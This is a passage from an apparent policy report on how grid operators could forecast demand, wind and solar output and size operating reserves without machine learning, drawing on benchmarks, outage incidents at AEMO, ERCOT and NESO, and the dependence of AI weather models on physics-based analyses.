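The record covers only about four weeks of a mild season. Giving the foundation models weather data changed their load errors only slightly, from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase among those that accept such data directly. Weather would matter much more in a heat wave or a January freeze, and a forecast from past load alone would probably fall further behind.

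Hertel and colleagues tested load forecasts for the German state of Baden-Württemberg over a longer period, 2024 and 2025. Their baseline reused the load from the same hour of the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). Every model beat it, and the best, a Transformer neural network, had 59.6% less error. An operator who fell back from that network to the baseline would therefore have about two and a half times the error.

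This benchmark is limited evidence about a halt for two reasons. Its linear model uses 30 days of hourly load and weather to predict 96 hours, which by the paper's description requires roughly 900,000 coefficients. That many coefficients make it a learned model, so it would stop in a full halt. The researchers also used recorded weather instead of forecasts, and they warn that errors would be higher in real use.

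Real weather errors would also shrink the gap between methods in percentage terms. Suppose that weather and the demand model each cause a typical error of 2%. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the total is about 2.8%. If a halt raised the model's part by 40%, the total would rise to about 3.4%, which is only 22% higher.

Regression seems to work tolerably well for planning further ahead. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) compared methods of predicting daily peaks for scheduling equipment outages, using seven years of data and a 365-day test period. LightGBM came first, with a mean absolute percentage error 42.4% better than the baseline's. Linear regression came third, at 8.0%. A planner choosing a week for line maintenance can usually allow for the larger error by leaving a wider margin.

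Learned models also forecast some days badly. In the German test, the foundation model Chronos-2 made large errors around holidays. It predicted demand correctly for Ascension Day but not for the long weekend that followed, and it overestimated demand before Christmas, when many people take the whole week off. An experienced forecaster with records from past Christmases might well have done better.

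Foundation models also make the two kinds of halt harder to distinguish. They are general-purpose in that one model can forecast prices, wind or load, but they are small enough to run on an ordinary server. An outage at a large AI provider wouldn't stop a copy the operator had already downloaded, but a legal order against "foundation models" might.

### Where the conventional methods are weakest

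Extreme weather is the most serious weakness of these methods, because it raises demand and few past days are comparable. PJM's load changes by about 400 MW per degree Fahrenheit in one part of the temperature range and by about 2,600 MW in the steepest part, on hot days, where a three-degree error in the temperature forecast changes the load forecast by about 7,800 MW. A regression with one slope for all warm weather would average these rates and forecast too little demand on the hottest afternoons. Letting the slope change again at high temperatures helps, but few past days are hot enough to estimate the new slope. Similar-day matching is even less reliable at record temperatures, because no past day matches them.

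The same shortage of examples limits learned models. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* notes that modern methods are accurate on average but can fail in events such as the winter storm of December 2022, and EPRI proposes to create additional training data for such cases. Tree ensembles' predictions also mostly flatten out beyond the range of their training data, whereas a regression line keeps rising, so regression might even be more accurate in record heat.

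Part of the error in demand forecasts during extreme weather comes from the temperature forecast. Santee Cooper's demand changes by 100 MW per degree, so an error in the temperature forecast carries into the demand forecast whether a neural network or a spreadsheet converts temperature into load. The utility said that running short on a freezing day or a scorching afternoon could cost it up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, Utility Dive reported. Google's learned weather model may reduce these temperature errors, but a Google director said at the same event that physics-based forecasts do a pretty good job for the first 24 to 48 hours, the period that matters most for committing plants.

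Sudden changes in behaviour cause a different problem. During the lockdowns of spring 2020, weekday peaks in demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. Any model fitted to earlier years, with or without machine learning, would have produced forecasts that were too high. PJM gives this as an example of model degradation, and adds that it can be hard to tell when a model has degraded enough to justify retraining it or switching to a backup.

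Smoothing handles this kind of change fairly well. If demand dropped by 10.4% overnight and stayed there, a daily correction with a set to 0.3 would remove 30% of the remaining error each day. After seven updates, the error would be less than 1% of load. Operators could also lower the forecast by a tenth themselves, which would take an afternoon.

Data centres are hard to forecast mainly while they are being built and connected. *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid* (Chernyakhovskiy, 2026) assumes for planning purposes that a data centre may use 40% to 90% of its computing capacity. PJM's *Load Forecasting* points out that a data centre's consumption is fairly predictable once it is running around the clock. A regression fitted to last year's data would leave out a new 300 MW site's demand in every hour, but a forecaster who knows about the site can add 300 MW by hand. That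 depends on the owner telling the system operator when the site will start and how quickly it will grow.

Customers who respond to prices are harder to forecast with a simple equation. Some large industrial users shut down when power becomes expensive, and the price depends partly on whether they shut down. ERCOT's tool for large flexible loads averages seven kinds of model, mostly based on decision trees, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. In August 2025, ERCOT listed broader forecasts of price-responsive demand as only a potential use, so it was evidently managing without them then.

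The conventional substitute is a table showing the price at which each large customer has stopped drawing power and how many megawatts it dropped. This could work well for a few dozen big sites, but the table would go out of date whenever a customer signed a new contract, and it would miss thousands of small users.

ERCOT's matching tool for batteries forecasts how much energy they will hold, for the whole system and for each battery. A battery that holds 60 megawatt-hours and delivers 50 MW for an hour has about 10 megawatt-hours left, ignoring losses. That arithmetic is easy, but predicting when the owner will sell is difficult. Without the tool, staff could start from the current charge readings and the owners' schedules, and assume that batteries charge when power is cheap and discharge in the evening. This would probably work on an ordinary day but fail when many owners change their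 plans at once.

*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes MISO staff, describes a move from forecasts for large zones to forecasts for individual points on the network. The local forecasts are less accurate, and there are too many for human experts to manage closely. After a halt to machine learning, staff could forecast each zone and divide the total among its substations in fixed proportions. That would keep the system-wide balance about right but make local overloads harder to predict.

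### The likely increase in error

For a grid with a well-built and practised fallback, a full halt would raise the average day-ahead demand forecast error by an estimated 20% to 50%. The live European test supports this range. Its regression on past load had 21% more error than LightGBM, 37% more than the grid operators and 52% more than the best combination of learned models. A regression that also handled temperature properly could do better. The operators' judgement would help too, though none of these tests measured it.

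Grid operators who had to improvise by copying an earlier day's load should expect roughly 65% to 150% more forecast error. The lower figure comes from comparing last week's load with the European operators' forecasts, and the higher one from the German benchmark. A carelessly built regression could also produce errors at the top of that range.

If the normal MAPE is 2%, a practised fallback would raise it to between 2.4% and 3%, and copying a past day would raise it to between 3.3% and 5%. On a system with 100,000 MW of load, the average miss would grow from 2,000 MW to at most 3,000 MW with the fallback and 5,000 MW with a copied day. These are averages over ordinary days. There is too little evidence to give a range for record heat or cold, and an operator without its usual models should assume that the forecast could be wrong by much more in those conditions.

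## Forecasting wind and solar power without machine learning

Net load also depends on wind and solar output. People keep similar habits from week to week, so forecasters can predict demand fairly well from last week's, but last week's wind is almost no guide to tomorrow's. They therefore forecast wind and solar output from weather forecasts or, for the next few hours, from recent measurements and pictures of the clouds.

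Operators could keep forecasting wind and solar power in a full halt to machine learning as long as weather agencies keep running physics-based weather models, which calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of motion and heat. The big agencies still run these models, although they now run AI models too.

### From weather observations to a fleet forecast

Weather agencies collect readings from satellites, planes, sea buoys and ground stations, and a weather model turns them into a forecast of wind, cloud and temperature. The power forecaster corrects the model's regular errors, converts the result into megawatts for each wind or solar farm, and adds up the farms' output and an estimate for rooftop panels. Machine learning can be used at every step.

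| Step | Learned method | Conventional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | AI weather model | Physics-based weather model |
| Correction of regular errors | Neural network or tree ensemble | Average past error, or a regression |
| Clouds in the next few hours | Neural network using satellite or sky-camera images | Cloud motion measured from successive images |
| Conversion to power | Learned power curve | Manufacturer's curve or physical model |
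| Unmetered rooftop solar | Learned estimate | Scaling up from a metered sample |

Weather forecasts need correcting because a weather model divides the world into squares several kilometres wide and can't represent every ridge or valley. It might forecast wind 0.5 metres per second too low at one farm for months. Forecasters conventionally correct this by adding back the average past error, perhaps separately for each season and wind direction. Even simple statistical corrections improve solar forecasts a good deal, so an operator that loses a learned correction should switch to a simple one rather than use the raw forecast.

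The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid in the country's east and south. Its *Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System (AWEFS) and Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* (2023) describes forecasts for the next five minutes, two hours, 40 hours and eight days. The five-minute forecast depends on live measurements from each farm. The 40-hour and eight-day forecasts depend on weather data from several commercial vendors and on how many turbines or inverters the owners expect to be available. Any of these vendors may use an AI weather model, so an assessor would have to ask each one whether it does.

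### Converting weather into megawatts

The power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed. At moderate speeds, a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high therefore makes the calculated power about 33% too high (1.1³ = 1.33). In stronger wind a turbine's output levels off at its maximum, and in a storm (commonly above about 25 metres per second) the turbine shuts down to protect itself. A small error near that speed can change the forecast for a whole wind farm from full output to zero. AEMO warns that its wind forecasts may be less accurate in these conditions, and lets farms report how many turbines have stopped.

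A manufacturer's power curve gives the output at each wind speed, and staff can store it as a short table. Wind farms often produce less than the curve predicts because turbines take wind from those behind them and blades wear. AEMO therefore adjusts its curves to match measured output, every day for wind farms and every three months for solar farms. A curve with one or two inputs counts as a simple model, so this method could continue under a full halt even though software fits the curves.

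For solar panels, a basic physical model is:

Power = capacity × (sunlight on the panel ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 0.004 × (panel temperature − 25)) × 0.9

Sunlight is measured in watts per square metre and temperature in degrees Celsius. The factor of 0.9 is a typical allowance for losses. A 5 MW solar farm receiving 800 watts per square metre of sunlight, with panels at 45°C, would produce about 3.3 MW.

The formula is easy, but sunlight on the panel depends on its tilt and direction, which operators often don't know for small installations. Lanzilao and Meyer (2026), in *Intraday spatiotemporal PV power prediction at national scale*, faced this problem with 6,434 Swiss installations and trained a separate tree ensemble for each one. A full halt would stop all of these models. They also cite an earlier result in which sunlight alone accounted for 98% of the variation in output. A regression for each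 installation would therefore probably capture most of the variation, though it would be less accurate in the Alps, where a mountain can block the winter sun for hours.

### Clouds and wind in the next few hours

The simplest short-term forecast is persistence, which assumes that output will stay as it is. For solar power, forecasters can improve on this by accounting for the sun's movement. They use a clear-sky model to calculate how much sunlight would arrive without clouds, and assume that the ratio of actual to clear-sky sunlight, called the clear-sky index, will stay the same. If 420 watts per square metre arrive at 10 a.m. and a clear sky would give 600, the index is 0.7. If a clear sky would give 800 at noon, the noon forecast is 0.7 × 800 = 560 watts per square metre, compared with 420 under plain persistence.

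Satellite images improve on this because they show which clouds are approaching. Optical flow, a technique that requires no learned model, compares successive images to calculate the speed and direction of each patch of cloud, then predicts where the patch will move. Sky cameras can do something similar for a single solar farm, but each covers only a few square kilometres.

Lanzilao and Meyer compared satellite-based solar forecasts up to two hours ahead, using data from 2019 and 2020. The methods included SolarSTEPS, which combines optical flow with small linear equations for how clouds change, and SHADECast, a large generative neural network. These two gave the most accurate forecasts of the range of likely outcomes, while another neural network, IrradianceNet, had the lowest error for a single best estimate. All the satellite methods beat the physics-based weather model from the European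 Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), especially at the shortest lead times. That model produces only four forecasts a day, so its latest one may be hours old.

This is the best evidence that short-term solar forecasting can work without machine learning. SolarSTEPS takes 18 seconds on one ordinary server processor to produce ten possible forecasts for the region around Switzerland. Its main weakness is steadily growing or shrinking cloud cover. The study also used the tree ensembles to convert every method's sunlight forecast into power, so it compares cloud predictions but doesn't test a complete power forecast without learned models.

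Satellite images are less useful for forecasting wind power than solar power. Conventional wind forecasts usually start from current output and shift gradually towards the weather-based forecast over several hours.

### The skill score and Britain's solar forecasts

Forecasters often compare methods with a skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a reference forecast)

A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the reference was better.

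For example, Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) worked with Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit that develops open-source forecasts, on a solar forecast now called Quartz. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that NESO's existing model had an average error of 650 MW in 2021 for forecasts up to two hours ahead. Open Climate Fix's first set of models reduced this to 233 MW, so the skill score was 1 − 233 ÷ 650 = 0.64. A later model reached 190 MW on the same data, for a score of 0.71.

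If a halt sent NESO back to its 2021 model, the forecast error would be 2.8 to 3.4 times as large. But Quartz introduced satellite images along with neural networks, and the Swiss results suggest that much of the gain could have come from the images. If optical flow had achieved an error of 350 MW in Britain, the best learned model's skill score against it would be only 0.46. A high skill score can mean that the reference was weak, so an assessor should ask for a comparison with the method that would replace the learned model.

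Later comparisons show a smaller difference. By the end of the project's third stage, Quartz had 38% to 39% less error than the two other forecasts NESO used, so returning to either would have raised the error by slightly more than 60%. The difference was larger for the frequency of large errors than for the average error. NESO's own forecasting platform missed by 1,000 MW on 23% of days, compared with 5% for Quartz.

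NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes Quartz as fully integrated into the control room and able to forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Quartz uses a neural network for the first six hours, a tree ensemble after eight hours, and a blend of the two in between. A full halt would stop all of these models. They could keep running under a general-model halt, although Quartz runs on Amazon's cloud and could be lost in an outage there.

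NESO needs a substitute for Quartz in any case. Quartz has been available more than 99.5% of the time, which still allows up to about 44 hours of downtime a year. NESO could use those hours to find out how well the control room does without it.

Open Climate Fix recently trained a model to predict cloud movements from satellite images. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits the model with making solar forecasts two hours ahead 5% more accurate. Optical flow can also predict cloud movements without machine learning, so an operator who had it ready might lose only part of that 5%.

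### Estimating rooftop solar

Rooftop solar panels usually sit behind a customer's meter, so grid operators can't measure their output directly and have to estimate it. An error in that estimate looks like an error in the demand forecast.

Vorrath and Hannam (2026), in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, report that rooftop panels met 99.9% of supply in one Australian state, where demand on the grid fell to 2 MW. Those figures imply total consumption of very roughly 2,000 MW, so a 5% error in the estimate of rooftop output would be about 100 MW, or fifty times the demand left for the grid.

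The conventional way to estimate rooftop output is to scale up from a sample. Suppose the panels on 1,000 metered homes have a total capacity of 4 MW and are producing 2.2 MW, or 55% of capacity. If the region has 5,000 MW of rooftop panels, the estimate is 0.55 × 5,000 = 2,750 MW. To predict tomorrow's output, forecasters replace the measured 55% with a percentage from the weather forecast and the physical model.

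This arithmetic would still work under a full halt, but it depends on accurate records of installed panels. If the true capacity were 5,400 MW, the estimate would be 220 MW too low. The sample also has to resemble the region, and homes under one bank of cloud can't represent a whole state, so it helps to scale up each district separately.

Machine-learning models need most of the same data. NESO's Quartz uses live readings that panel owners share on a public website, along with estimates of regional solar generation from a service called PVLive. NESO found that PVLive's national estimate doesn't equal the sum of its regional ones. The "actual" output that forecasters use to measure their errors is therefore partly an estimate. So an operator should keep the sample and the capacity records up to date whether or not it uses machine learning.

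### What happened when Australian forecasts failed

Australia tested persistence by accident on 11 March 2025, when AEMO's wind and solar forecasts for dispatch stopped after the 16:00 interval, according to *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* (Corbet, 2025). The forecasts did not return to normal until 09:40 the next morning. AEMO's systems substituted the latest measured output of each affected farm. These farms had 3,668 MW available at the time of the switch. Corbet's early account mentions no disturbance to the grid.

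Persistence is most defensible five minutes ahead, but even then it overestimates solar output as the sun sets. If output fell steadily from 3,000 MW to zero over two hours, persistence would be 125 MW too high in every five-minute interval. A clear-sky model would remove most of this error. AEMO's normal system has an adjustment for morning and afternoon, which the substitute lacks.

The same system failed again for four hours on the evening of 10 November 2026, according to *Solar and wind forecasting systems experience 4 hour outage* (2026) on WattClarity, a website about the Australian power market. Much of that outage was probably after dark, so it was a better test for wind than for solar.

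AEMO's written fallback is much weaker beyond the next few minutes. If AEMO withdraws a grossly inaccurate forecast, then until it enters a replacement, the system holds current output constant for forecasts up to 40 hours ahead and assumes zero output for the eight-day forecast. Holding a noon reading constant would predict full solar output at midnight, and assuming zero would make the grid appear short of power all week. These rules, dated August 2023, make sense for one faulty farm, but in a full halt affecting hundreds of farms, staff would need a conventional forecast ready to load.

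A wrong forecast can be more dangerous than a missing one. Many Australian wind and solar farms supply their own forecasts, which can take priority over AEMO's in dispatch, according to WattClarity's *Adoption and use of dispatch self-forecasting for wind units, Q1 2025* (2025). On 19 August 2025, an error at one forecasting company sent AEMO forecasts of zero for several farms. AEMO's software set their output targets to zero, but many kept generating close to their previous output. The gap between target and actual output reached about 1,700 MW and pushed frequency up to 50.21 Hz, according to WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025).

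Frequency took about 19 minutes to return to its normal band. The company spotted the problem and withdrew its forecasts, AEMO's systems automatically switched to their own, and AEMO increased the reserves that lower frequency. The fallback worked only after the company withdrew the bad forecasts, so in a halt each supplier should send a clear "no forecast" signal rather than a zero, which dispatch software may treat as a real forecast.

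### Day-ahead errors in Texas and elsewhere

Published forecast errors show how much error operators already tolerate, though the figures come from different places and seasons. The Texas figures in the table come from Enverus, an energy-data company that sells competing forecasts and chose the dates. The Alberta figures come from *Day Ahead Wind & Solar Power Forecast* (2024), by the province's system operator, AESO. Solargis, a solar-data company, tested forecasts from conventional-style numerical weather models at 153 sites worldwide.

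| Forecast, about a day ahead | Period | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, solar | 18–30 June 2026 | 1,705 MW, or 5.0% of capacity |
| ERCOT, wind | 27–30 October 2025 | 1,401–3,739 MW, or 5%–13% of capacity |
| AESO, wind and solar | October 2024 | 6.0% |
| AESO, wind and solar | November 2024 | 4.0% |
| Solargis, sunlight | 2025 | 6.15% |

The forecast error in Alberta was one and a half times as large in October as in November, even though the operator bought the forecasts for both months from the same German company, Energy & Meteo Systems. Month-to-month variation like this could easily hide a moderate loss of accuracy from halting machine learning. To measure the loss, an operator would have to run machine-learning and conventional forecasts on the same days.

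ERCOT already warns its staff and market participants about possible forecast errors two days ahead. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rated the potential error as low for demand (below 1,500 MW), medium for wind and solar (1,500 to 3,000 MW each), and high for net load (above 4,000 MW). Because wind and solar can fall short at the same time, checking each forecast separately would understate the risk.

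ERCOT's *Notice of issue with reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025) shows that it also publishes hourly wind and solar forecasts from each of its models. An assessor could find out which models use machine learning, then use these forecasts to see how each model performs alone. If one of them doesn't use machine learning, ERCOT already has a fallback whose forecasts are on public record.

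German transmission operators began using neural networks to forecast wind power around 2001. Spain's Red Eléctrica started forecasting at about the same time with a tool that combined several statistical models. Spain may therefore be better placed to forecast without machine learning, if anyone has kept the old tool and still knows how to run it.

Few public figures isolate machine learning's contribution to day-ahead forecasts. *How we improved day-ahead solar forecasts by 9% with an attention-based model* (Riches, 2026), from the solar-forecasting company Solcast, reports a 9% gain in the accuracy of sunlight forecasts from 4 to 48 hours ahead after the company added a neural network that corrects weather models' regular errors. If that means 9% less error, removing the network would raise the error by about 10%. Removing all machine learning would raise it more, since Solcast was already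 using other trained models.

Good engineering may matter as much as machine learning. During the June 2026 heat wave in Texas, ERCOT's solar forecast had 61% more error than Enverus's, even though ERCOT has every reason to forecast well. ERCOT's forecast was consistently too high, and a simple correction for average error might have reduced this problem.

An operator with a practised fallback could reasonably plan for a full halt to machine learning to raise day-ahead wind and solar forecast errors by 10% to 30%. The lower figure comes from Solcast, and the upper one is a judgement that allows for the loss of learned power curves and blending. For solar forecasts a few hours ahead, errors could rise only slightly if optical flow is ready to run, or by 60% or more without it, as the British figures suggest. These estimates assume that physics-based weather forecasts remain available.

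### How AI weather models depend on physics

ECMWF, which serves 35 countries, began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally in February 2025. AIFS learned from past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it repeats that prediction to forecast further ahead. ECMWF (2026) compares the gain over physics-based models to about ten years of research and development. ECMWF also found that the version that produces many possible forecasts runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

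ECMWF still runs its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), in full, and upgraded it on the same day as the AIFS, 12 May 2026. The IFS calculates the weather at grid points about 9 km apart, compared with about 31 km for the AIFS ensemble. The finer grid gives wind forecasters more detail around hills and coasts.

AIFS can't start a forecast without the physics-based system. Every forecast needs an analysis, which is a complete estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. ECMWF makes one by combining around 60 million observations with the previous short-term forecast, using a method called 4D-Var. This method searches for a starting state that fits both the earlier forecast and the observations taken over several hours, using the physics-based model to connect the observations in time. It resembles state estimation on a power grid, but with equations for air instead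 of circuits. In a 2026 presentation, ECMWF said that AIFS has a "hard dependency" on this analysis.

AI weather models also depend on physics-based models for their training data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that AI models mostly learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The AI models also use the daily analyses.

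Two problems at ECMWF show how closely AIFS is tied to the IFS. After an IFS upgrade changed the soil-moisture values in the analysis, AIFS produced blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) explains that AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rainfall, and engineers had to correct the analysis and retrain the model. The May 2026 upgrade made the analysis more accurate, but in tests the older AIFS produced worse forecasts when it started from the new analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Retraining reversed nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

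If a utility uses an AI weather model, its demand and solar forecasts could get worse for this reason even if it changes nothing itself. It should ask its supplier for notice of upgrades to the analysis as well as to the AI model.

NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the main one as an imitation of NOAA's physics-based global model, made by retraining a Google model. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that the AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours in early results. A six-day forecast became roughly as good as a five-day one had been.

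NOAA's third system combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combination consistently beats either group alone, so the physics-based forecasts still add information. The AI ensemble also takes its starting conditions from the physics-based ensemble.

*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how Google's GraphCast, the model behind NOAA's ensemble, was trained to step from one analysis to the next. Google's newer WeatherNext 2, which Santee Cooper plans to use, probably depends on analyses too. A utility should ask Google which agency's analysis starts each forecast and what happens if that analysis arrives late.

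AI weather models rely on physics-based forecasting systems, which currently rely very little on machine learning. A full halt would stop AIFS, NOAA's AI systems and Google's models, but the physics-based forecasts would continue. For day-ahead scheduling, grid operators would return to the kind of weather forecast that nearly all of them used before 2025, with later upgrades. They would lose more accuracy in forecasts five to ten days ahead, which they use to plan maintenance and prepare for storms. Physics-based forecasts could come to rely more on machine learning, because ECMWF is also researching learned corrections to the IFS. Engineers would need to be able to switch those corrections off.

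### If weather agencies retired their physics-based models

ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it doesn't aim to replace physics-based modelling, but it is developing systems that learn to forecast directly from observations, without an analysis, and has a working prototype. Such a system would be faster and would protect AI forecasts from changes in the IFS. ECMWF also wants to be less exposed to changes in the supercomputer market, since physics-based models need a lot of supercomputing power.

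Those are good reasons to build the new system, but they could eventually lead agencies to stop funding the old one. At present, shutting down the physics-based models would also stop the AI models that start from their analyses. If observation-only systems become reliable enough to replace both, an agency could close the IFS without immediate harm to its forecasts. A full halt to machine learning after that would leave power forecasters with persistence, satellite images and seasonal averages. They could forecast the next few hours with these, but would have little useful information about tomorrow's wind.

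Restarting a retired physics-based weather model would probably take much longer than restarting a power forecast. Besides the model's code, the weather agency would need a supercomputer, software that prepares observations from current satellites, and people who know how to run both. ECMWF's 2026 presentation describes standalone AI systems as not yet operationally proven, so grid operators still have time to tell weather agencies that they need the physics-based forecasts as a fallback.

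## What larger forecast errors cost in reserves, money and shortage risk

If operators have a practised fallback, a full halt to machine learning would raise day-ahead forecast errors by an estimated 20% to 50% for demand and 10% to 30% for wind and solar. Operators can cover larger errors by holding more operating reserve, which costs money. If the grid has too little spare capacity for that, the risk of blackouts rises instead.

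### From three errors to one reserve

The error in net load combines the errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts. These partly cancel, because demand may be higher than forecast in the same hour that wind is stronger than forecast. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

σ(net load) = √(σ(demand)² + σ(wind)² + σ(solar)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the forecast errors, which measures how widely they spread around their average. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, σ is about 25% larger than the average absolute error that operators often publish.

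Suppose a grid's forecast errors have standard deviations of 600 MW for demand, 900 MW for wind and 600 MW for solar. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 1,240 MW, less than their 2,100 MW sum. If a halt to machine learning raised the three figures to 800, 1,200 and 900 MW, the combined standard deviation would be 1,700 MW.

A simple rule is to hold a fixed multiple of σ as reserve. If the multiple is three and forecast errors are normally distributed, shortfalls would exceed the reserve in about 12 hours a year. Under this rule, larger errors would require this grid to raise its reserve from 3,710 to 5,100 MW. The increase of about 1,390 MW is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

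That example is slightly pessimistic. Applying the estimates for a practised fallback to the same grid gives an increase of 460 to 1,300 MW.

The formula squares each error, so the largest one affects the reserve most. Raising the wind error alone by a third would add about 700 MW to the reserve, compared with about 325 MW for the same increase in the demand error alone. An operator of this grid should therefore improve its fallback wind forecast first.

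### Correlated errors and fat tails

The errors are often correlated. A weather front that arrives early can bring cold air and thick cloud, which raises heating demand and cuts solar output. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3 in the direction of a shortage, the halt in the example adds about 1,750 MW of reserve, compared with 1,390 MW if the errors are independent.

A halt could also make errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts correlated. If an operator that had used several weather suppliers now based all three forecasts on a single physics-based model, one misplaced front would affect them all at once. If the correlation rose from zero to 0.3 while the errors grew, the extra reserve would be about 2,690 MW, almost twice the original figure. Keeping a second weather source could therefore reduce the reserve needed by more than improving any one forecast would.

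Some correlations between forecast errors reduce the error in net load. For example, unexpected cloud on a hot day reduces solar output but also the need for air conditioning. Operators can avoid guessing the size of these effects by calculating σ directly from past errors in net load, which already include them.

Large errors also tend to be more common than the normal distribution predicts. If errors followed a fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) with the same sigma, they would exceed a three-sigma reserve in about 58 hours a year instead of 12. Getting back to 12 hours would take a reserve of about 4.7 sigma, and the halt would then add about 2,170 MW to the reserve. The number of sigmas chosen can therefore affect the size of the reserve as much as losing the learned models does.

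### What the extra reserve would cost

German prices from June 2019 show how much the cost can vary. On the morning of 29 June, the highest accepted bid for manually activated reserve was €152 per MW for a four-hour block, according to Next Kraftwerke, a company that pools small power plants and had campaigned against the pricing rules at the time. At that price, 1,390 MW would cost about €211,000 per block, or €1.3 million a day.

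In the next block, from noon to 4 p.m., the highest accepted bid was €37,856 per MW. The bidder sold 96 MW at that price and earned around €3.5 million. The grid operators had just doubled the amount they wanted to buy, to about 2,000 MW, and were having to accept the most expensive offers. If they had asked for another 1,000 MW, the last megawatt would have cost almost €100,000.

Reserve is much cheaper in quiet times. By the same account, holding it cost German customers only €7.5 million in the second quarter of 2018. If that paid for about 1,000 MW, the extra 1,390 MW would have cost around €115,000 a day at the same price. A halt would probably raise prices well above this level, because neighbouring operators would all want more reserve in the same week.

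Reserve can also make ordinary electricity more expensive, because a plant that holds capacity back can't sell it as energy. In June 2023, Texas introduced a new reserve product that nearly doubled the online reserves it required. The independent market monitor estimated that the product had cost $608 million within months, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT IMM Raises Concerns over Newest Ancillary Service*. Texas has since redesigned its market to divide capacity between energy and reserve every five minutes, so the same increase in reserves might cost less now.

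The operator may also order plants to start when the market hasn't scheduled enough of them. In Texas, a cooperative and the market monitor disagree about how reserve targets affect these orders. *Comments on ERCOT's 2027 Ancillary Service Methodology* (Holt and Ögelman, 2026), written for the cooperative, raises the concern that a low target leads to more orders. The monitor's *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology* (McDonald and Reimers, 2026) predicts more orders from a high target, because the software recommends starting plants until the target is met. It notes that such orders have been about ten times as common since ERCOT raised its reserve settings in 2022 as they were before the winter storm of 2021. Whichever view is right, operators who distrusted their forecasts after a halt would probably order more plants to start.

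### How operators set reserves and what they would return to

The oldest way to set reserves is to hold a fixed amount, such as enough to replace the largest power plant. Britain's conventional method is slightly more flexible. NESO describes reserve levels that are set for a season and vary only by time of day and type of day, with a minimum of 400 MW in its example.

NESO also has Dynamic Reserve Setting, a group of machine-learning models that recommend reserve levels from current conditions, such as wind forecasts. In a full halt, NESO would return to the seasonal levels, which don't account for daily weather, according to the Smith Institute, the mathematics company that developed the models. Reserve setting is one of the easier functions to replace, because the old method is little more than a table. But NESO would have to raise the figures in that table if its forecasts had also become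 worse. Another NESO project, *Regional Reserve (DRS)*, aims to predict how much reserve each part of the country needs. If NESO comes to rely on it, the national table won't be a full replacement.

ESIG's *An Imbalance Reserve Product to Manage Uncertainty between the Day-ahead and Real-time* (2024) says that California's grid operator, CAISO, designed its day-ahead reserve around the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of past errors in load, wind and solar forecasts. CAISO estimates these percentiles with quantile regression, which finds the level that outcomes will exceed in a chosen share of cases, rather than the average outcome that ordinary regression estimates. For the 97.5th percentile, the fitting procedure penalizes an outcome above the estimate 39 times as heavily as an equal miss below it, which raises the estimate until only 2.5% of outcomes exceed it.

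On the invented grid with normal errors, the upper percentile would be 1.96 sigma, so the halt would add about 910 MW. That is less than under the three-sigma rule, but errors would exceed the reserve for about 220 hours a year, and the operator would then need other resources. CAISO has since proposed a lower percentile. *Comments on 3/24 DAME Configurable Parameters Working Group*, from its market monitor, DMM, supports the change and recommends going further.

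CAISO (2025) calls its current version "mosaic" regression. The first stage estimates the uncertainty in each component, and the second estimates the uncertainty in net demand. DMM (2026) still describes this method in a June report. The method would probably remain usable under a full halt, as simple regression, if it uses a modest number of inputs.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sets reserves using Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and counting how often something goes wrong. *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary* (Mago, 2026) describes the method. The software combines net-load forecast errors with power-plant failures, then subtracts a credit for spare capacity that should be available anyway. It raises the reserve until the chance of falling below a threshold is low enough. ERCOT repeats this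 for each hour of the day in each month, which gives 288 requirements.

The Texas method uses no machine learning, and ERCOT did not list reserve setting among its uses of the technology in August 2025. But ERCOT is discussing a dynamic method for 2028, according to its meeting minutes (ERCOT, 2026). If that method includes a machine-learning model, the current table of 288 values would be the natural fallback.

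| Operator | Current method | Effect of a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| NESO, Britain | Learned models available alongside seasonal levels | Return to seasonal levels, raised for larger errors |
| CAISO, California | Two-stage quantile regression | Method continues, but needs new error data |
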